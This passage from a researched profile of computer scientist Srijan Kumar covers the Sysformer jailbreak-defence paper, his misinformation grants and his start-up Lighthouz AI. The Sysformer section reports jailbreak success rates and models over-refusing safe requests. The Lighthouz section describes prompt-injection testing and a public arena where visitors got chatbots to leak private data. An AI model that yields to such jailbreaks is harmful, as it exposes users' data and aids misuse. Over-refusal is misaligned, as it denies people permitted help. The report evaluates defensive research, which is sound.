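The first sum keeps the top K items in order, and the second keeps the items below from overtaking them. Suppose K = 2 and the original order was A, B, C, D. If the new scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.45 and 0.2, B has overtaken A, which adds 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3 to the penalty. C is still below A, but by less than the required margin of 0.1, which adds another 0.05. D is far enough below B to add nothing, so the total is 0.35. In the experiments, K was 100. FINEST adds this penalty to the system's usual training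 goal of predicting the next item, because a system trained only to keep its lists stable could become less accurate.

After this training, the random deletions left about eight of TiSASRec's ten songs in place, and CASPER's deletions left about seven. The gain was smaller for BERT4Rec, from about five songs to six or seven. Five other fine-tuning methods had much less effect. Accuracy on LastFM rose slightly for all three systems, for example from an MRR of 0.154 to 0.164 for TiSASRec.

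A stable list can still be a bad one. FINEST preserves whatever the original system recommended, so if fake reviews had already distorted the reference lists, FINEST would help preserve the distortion. Some lists should also change easily. Oh and colleagues give the example of a new user with only a few clicks, each of which should affect the recommendations.

### Sysformer: a safety layer for language models

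Companies that deploy a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every user's request and is normally the same whatever the user asks. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the system prompt to each request. Kartik Sharma and Jin, both doctoral students, wrote the paper with Kumar and four researchers at Visa.

Sysformer is a small neural network attached to the input of a language model. It takes the system prompt and the user's request as embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and changes the system prompt's embeddings before the model receives them. The changed embeddings need not correspond to any words. The language model stays fixed, which avoids retraining it and risking damage to its other abilities.

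The team trained Sysformer with a weighted combination of four aims:

- **Refusal:** the model should answer harmful requests with "I am sorry I cannot help you".
- **Compliance:** it should answer safe requests, either with a standard opening or as it would have done without Sysformer.
- **Separation:** harmful and safe requests should produce clearly different patterns inside the model.
- **Preservation:** the new system prompt should stay close to the original, so that the company's other instructions survive.

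In some versions, the team also trained it on ordinary questions and answers. The best weights differed between models, so each new model would need its own search.

The tests used five open models and two benchmarks. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful and 100 safe requests. StrongReject has 313 harmful ones, to which the team added the same 100 safe requests. It kept 30% of each set for testing. These are the shares of JailbreakBench requests that each model refused, first with a standard system prompt and then with Sysformer:

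| Model | Harmful, standard | Harmful, Sysformer | Safe, standard | Safe, Sysformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33% | 93% | 7% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 90% | 70% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 30% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 90% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 100% | 13% | 10% |

The abstract reports gains of up to 80% in refusing harmful requests and up to 90% in complying with safe ones. The 80% is a rise in percentage points, from 10% to 90% for Phi. The 90% matches the relative fall in Llama-2's refusals of safe requests, from 70% to 7%. The test used only 30 requests of each kind, so one answer changes a result by more than three percentage points.

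Sysformer clearly helped the models that had refused too little. Llama-2 had refused too much, and Sysformer reduced this but also led it to answer more harmful requests. On StrongReject, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 81%. This is a success by the paper's main measure, the gap between the two refusal rates, but a company that cares most about blocking harmful requests might disagree.

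Sharma and colleagues also write that Sysformer matches or beats LoRA, a common method of retraining part of a model. But in their own results, Sysformer had the larger gap in five of ten comparisons, tied in one and lost in four, which is still respectable for a method that leaves the model unchanged.

The abstract is most misleading when it says the results "generalize well" to sophisticated jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training, such as adding a specially chosen string of characters to a request. When the team tried 16 kinds of jailbreak, Sysformer did no better than the simpler defences until they added examples of six of them to its training. They then tested 28 kinds, 22 of them new to Sysformer. Average refusal rates on the new attacks ranged from 48% for Zephyr to 73% for Mistral and were not much better on the familiar ones, so an attacker who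 can try several tricks would often get through.

None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), because training Sysformer on larger ones needed too much memory. The paper leaves larger models to future work. It also says that computing demands grow with prompt length, and that Sysformer could create a new weakness because users' requests now influence the system prompt meant to restrain them.

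Kumar's page on dblp, a database of computer science papers, lists UniGuard, a defence against jailbreaks for models that handle both images and text, which Oh, Jin, Verma and others released in November 2024. Two papers followed in early 2025: a survey led by He on how crowds combat misinformation, and one by Julius Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar on whether it matters if a model receives a persona as text or as an image.

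### His public views

Kumar wants to make web safety "agile and proactive" instead of "slow and reactive" by predicting what malicious users will do next and building detectors that still work when they change tactics. He argues that each company sees only part of the problem, so platforms should share data about misinformation and hate speech, as they already do about terrorism and child sexual abuse. In one of the group's studies, of 3,000 social media posts and 991 YouTube videos, over 80% of the misinformation posts that linked to a video used it to support their claims.

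The case for sharing data is stronger than the case for acting on predictions about individuals. A platform that acts early will sometimes act against people who were never going to do anything wrong, and the ban evasion study shows how uncertain such predictions can be. The study also warns against punishing people on suspicion, which limits how proactive a platform can fairly be.

Kumar has also taken part in the public discussion of AI regulation. His Georgia Tech profile page lists among his news appearances the university's *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Georgia Tech experts discussed President Biden's executive order on AI. The clearest statement on catastrophic risk in the research described here is in the opening of the Sysformer paper, where Kumar and his six co-authors write that unregulated progress in language models poses "extreme societal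 risks", such as automated warfare, inequality and misinformation.

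## Which awards and grants has he received, and where does he work now?

Kumar's first research prizes were for his doctoral work at Maryland. Most of his later awards and grants recognised or funded his research on misinformation and on detectors that are harder to fool. The main awards below come from his Georgia Tech page, with some dates from the university's April 2023 announcement, *Faculty Receives NSF CAREER Award to Detect and Counter Social Media Misinformation*.

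| Year | Award | Awarding body | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 or 2018 | Larry S. Davis Doctoral Dissertation Award | University of Maryland's computer science department | His dissertation |
| 2017 | Best paper, honourable mention | WWW, a conference on web research | The sockpuppet study |
| 2018 | Doctoral Dissertation Award, runner-up | SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery | His dissertation |
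| 2020 | Faculty research award | Facebook (now Meta) | Finding weaknesses in detectors of harmful users |
| No date given | Faculty research award | Adobe | No purpose given |
| 2022 | 30 Under 30 | *Forbes* magazine | Achievement before the age of 30 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Kavli Fellow | US National Academy of Sciences | Promise as a young scientist |
| 2023 | CAREER award | US National Science Foundation (NSF) | A plan to detect and counter misinformation |

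The sources disagree about two of these. Kumar dates the Davis award to 2017, the year he finished his doctorate, but Georgia Tech's research directory dates it to 2018. The directory also lists "best paper awards from WWW and ICDM". Kumar's publication list has only the honourable mention at WWW and no best paper award from ICDM, a data-mining conference. The closest entry is a 2016 paper on networks with positive and negative links, which he lists among ICDM's ten most cited papers of the previous five years. Kumar's version is more modest and more specific, so it is probably right.

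"Kavli Fellow" is a title the academy gives to young scientists it invites to its Kavli Frontiers of Science meetings. Kumar's other honours include a Georgia Tech teaching fellowship, a place in the 2023 New Faculty Highlights programme of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a best paper nomination that year for MisinfoCorrect, his group's program for drafting replies to false posts.

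Kumar shared the Facebook award with Duen Horng "Polo" Chau, a Georgia Tech colleague. It paid for work on a problem Kumar had raised at the end of his dissertation, that malicious users change their habits to escape detection. In Meta Research's *RFP winner Srijan Kumar shares his research on reducing cyber harm* (2022), Kumar said that his team could fool most detection systems into treating bad actors as real users by changing how they behaved. One resulting 2021 paper attacked classifiers with computer-written posts tailored to each user. According to Kumar, the paper was the first study of the trustworthiness of TIES, a fraud-detection model that Facebook used.

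### The CAREER plan

NSF gives CAREER awards to early-career faculty for a combined plan of research and teaching. Kumar's plan is to detect misinformation, make the detectors robust, and help ordinary users reply to it.

The detectors would evaluate a post partly by how other users respond to it. Kumar proposed to build them with signed graph neural networks, which distinguish positive links in a network from negative ones. For example, a reply supporting a post could count as a positive link and a reply disputing it as a negative one. If 15 of a post's 20 replies disputed it, that would be some reason to suspect the post.

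But replies are easy to fake. Someone with 50 accounts could add 50 replies supporting a false post or disputing an accurate one. Kumar warned in his proposal that such campaigns can make existing models label misinformation as true and true posts as false, so the second part of his plan was to develop models that resist this manipulation. REV2, his method for finding fraudulent reviewers, is vulnerable to the same tactic.

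The third part is a tool that suggests counter-responses using fact-checkers' existing work and advice on how to correct people effectively. MisinfoCorrect, which his group presented the same spring, could already draft replies but could not check the evidence in them. Published fact-checks could help with that if someone has already checked the claim.

Georgia Tech wrote in its award announcement that two-thirds of counter-responses are "uncivil, rude, and unsupported by evidence". That overstates the Covid study it seems to rely on, in which two-thirds of ordinary users' rebuttals had no link to evidence. The figure did not measure how many were rude.

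CAREER grants normally last five years, which would take Kumar's to about 2028, but it may have ended early. In April 2025, Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that NSF was terminating grants for research on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for teaching people about AI more than a year early, with no official explanation. Kumar's grant was about misinformation, but whether NSF terminated it is unconfirmed. His grant is probably number CNS-2239879, the highest of the five NSF grant numbers on his page.

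### Grants for work on health and elections

Kumar and his Georgia Tech colleague Munmun De Choudhury led an earlier NSF project on how social media affected mental health during the pandemic. It lasted a year and cost nearly $200,000, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Researchers Win Grant to Combat Misinformation About COVID and the 2020 Election*.

It led to a larger project on fact-checking, which NSF funded with $750,000 and which included partners at the University of Wisconsin and Washington State University. Kumar and De Choudhury were co-principal investigators. In Georgia Tech's *NSF Grant Could Lead to Better Computational Tools for Human Fact Checkers*, published in January 2022, Kumar said that fact-checkers spend hours on each article, choose only popular ones and cover few languages and regions. The Georgia Tech team planned software that would identify likely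 misinformation by who shared it and how it spread, as well as by its content. Their partners included journalists, psychologists and political scientists, who would study which corrections people trust.

Kumar was principal investigator of a two-year, $678,000 study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Georgia Tech announced the study in October 2022 in *Researchers to Study Connection Between Online Misinformation and Real-World Violence*. De Choudhury was again co-principal investigator, and Laura Schwab-Reese, a public health researcher at Purdue University, joined them. They also planned to work with the Anti-Defamation League, a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred.

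The team wanted to study health misinformation on Twitter and Reddit that encourages violence against Asian and Black people. In their proposal, they cited more than 11,000 reported incidents of violence and online aggression against Asians during the pandemic. Kumar and his colleagues planned to identify posts containing this misinformation, measure how common they were, find out whether they made readers more willing to do harm, and design ways to reduce them.

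Showing that the posts affect readers is by far the hardest of these tasks. The team planned an online dashboard to map the spread of the posts, and Georgia Tech said it would offer insight into the causal link between the posts and violent attitudes. A map alone cannot establish that link, because people who already hold violent attitudes may seek out such posts. The team would need an experiment, or at least a comparison of similar people who had and had not seen the posts.

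### Do Wikipedia, Twitter and Meta use his work?

Kumar and Georgia Tech have both cited the use of his software by large companies and websites as evidence that his research works outside the laboratory. The evidence for the Flipkart claim is fairly strong, since the retailer's own investigators tested REV2. The claims about three other organisations are harder to support.

Accounts differ on how far Wikipedia has gone in using Kumar's methods. Georgia Tech's research directory describes them as "being used in production" there, which would mean that they run routinely on the live site. Georgia Tech's *Srijan Kumar, AI and Online Safety Innovation Expert* (2023) uses the vaguer word "adopted". On his own page, where the latest entries are from 2023, Kumar writes that his work "is now being deployed on Wikipedia". Meta Research similarly reported in November 2022 that his team was working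 with Wikipedia to deploy the team's model for detecting ban evasion.

These statements may be about different programs. In 2017, Kumar expected the Wikimedia Foundation to implement parts of VEWS, his vandal detector, and the directory's list of awards stops at 2018, so its author may have meant VEWS. But all of these accounts come from Kumar, his university or a company that funded him, not from the foundation. There is evidence of an attempt to deploy the ban evasion model, but not enough to tell whether Wikipedia has ever relied on either program.

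Kumar makes a weaker claim about Twitter, writing that his work "has influenced" Birdwatch, the system now called Community Notes, in which users attach corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. He and Rohit Mujumdar, then a master's student, published a 2021 paper on a more robust way to score the reliability of Birdwatch's users. That makes some influence plausible, but Kumar doesn't say what Twitter changed as a result, and Twitter hasn't confirmed any influence.

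On Y Combinator's site, Kumar makes a stronger claim about Meta, that his AI systems "have been used" there. Meta's 2022 article describes a research relationship. Meta funded his proposal, worked with him on a 2021 workshop about misinformation, and published his account of building robust models "in a sandbox environment", a test setting separate from the live service. The article doesn't mention Meta using those models on Facebook or anywhere else. Meta could have adopted some of his work later, but the article would have been an obvious place to announce any earlier use.

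### Lighthouz AI

Kumar founded Lighthouz AI in 2023 with Sonali Pattnaik, who had led AI teams at the insurers Progressive and American Family and at Halliburton, an oil services company. In summer 2024 the start-up joined Y Combinator, an investor that runs a training programme for new companies. Atlanta AI Week also lists Z21 Ventures and Endiya Partners among Lighthouz's investors.

The company's first product was close to Kumar's research on AI security. It tested businesses' chatbots for false answers, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text a model reads. Consileon's *How Lighthouz AI works* (2024), a brochure from a German consultancy, explains the method. A language model used a customer's documents to write test questions and expected answers. The customer's experts could edit these, and a second model then compared the chatbot's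 replies with the expected answers.

The second model sorted each reply into one of five categories: correct and complete, correct but incomplete, correct with extra information, wrong, and no answer. If the expected answer was that refunds take 30 days and require a receipt, a chatbot that mentioned only the 30 days would be correct but incomplete. The method let a company run many tests cheaply, but one language model wrote the expected answers and another marked the replies, so it depended heavily on the experts to catch mistakes in the tests.

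In March 2024, Lighthouz also opened the Chatbot Guardrails Arena, a public contest on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors tried to make chatbots reveal private information and voted on the results. The company planned to turn the votes into an Elo ranking, a system used in chess that awards more points for beating a higher-rated opponent. Visitors soon found leaks, and one titled a report about a Google model "Gemini Pro returns sensitive information". Such a ranking depends on the attackers' skill, so a high place would show only that a chatbot had resisted the people who visited.

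By 2025 Lighthouz had moved to automating companies' invoices and payments, and it now concentrates on freight brokers. A broker finds a trucking company to carry a customer's goods, pays the trucker and bills the customer. Lighthouz's software reads the trucker's bill and the delivery documents, compares the charges with the agreed rate, and looks for duplicate bills, overcharging and missing paperwork. It approves bills that pass and sends the others to a person. For example, if a trucker agreed to $1,000 but billed $1,150 with no receipt for the extra $150, the software should hold the bill back.

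Checking bills for duplicates and overcharging is somewhat similar to Kumar's work on fraud. He says the software uses "dynamic knowledge graphs", which are networks of facts that change over time. His work on detecting trolls, hoaxes and misinformation has no obvious use in the business.

Lighthouz says that 70% to 85% of its customers' emails need no human attention, and that brokers send invoices 36% faster, receive payment five days sooner and cut back-office costs by 40%. It also says processing time falls from 3–5 days to under 24 hours. That would be a cut of at least two-thirds, so the 36% must measure something else or come from different customers. The company doesn't explain how it calculated these figures or how many brokers they cover.

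### His position in 2026

Kumar is chief executive and co-founder of Lighthouz, a company of eight people in Atlanta, according to Y Combinator's *Customer Success & Support Specialist*, a job advertisement online in August 2026.

His position at Georgia Tech is less clear. He kept working there after founding the company. Bing He (2024) names him as one of two advisers in *Leveraging AI to Combat Misinformation by Empowering Crowds and Evaluating Detectors*, a doctoral thesis from that August. In 2025, Atlanta AI Week introduced him as a Georgia Tech professor and the head of Lighthouz, and the Sysformer paper gave Georgia Tech as his affiliation. The Georgia Tech College of Computing directory still listed him as an assistant professor in March 2026.

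On Y Combinator's site, however, he calls himself a "professor-turned-entrepreneur" and writes that he has "been a Georgia Tech professor", which suggests he has left or at least reduced his role. His faculty page lists no teaching after autumn 2023, but its list of publications also stops that year, so he may have stopped updating the page. University directories can be out of date too. He may have resigned, taken leave or kept a reduced role, but these sources include no clear statement from him or the university.
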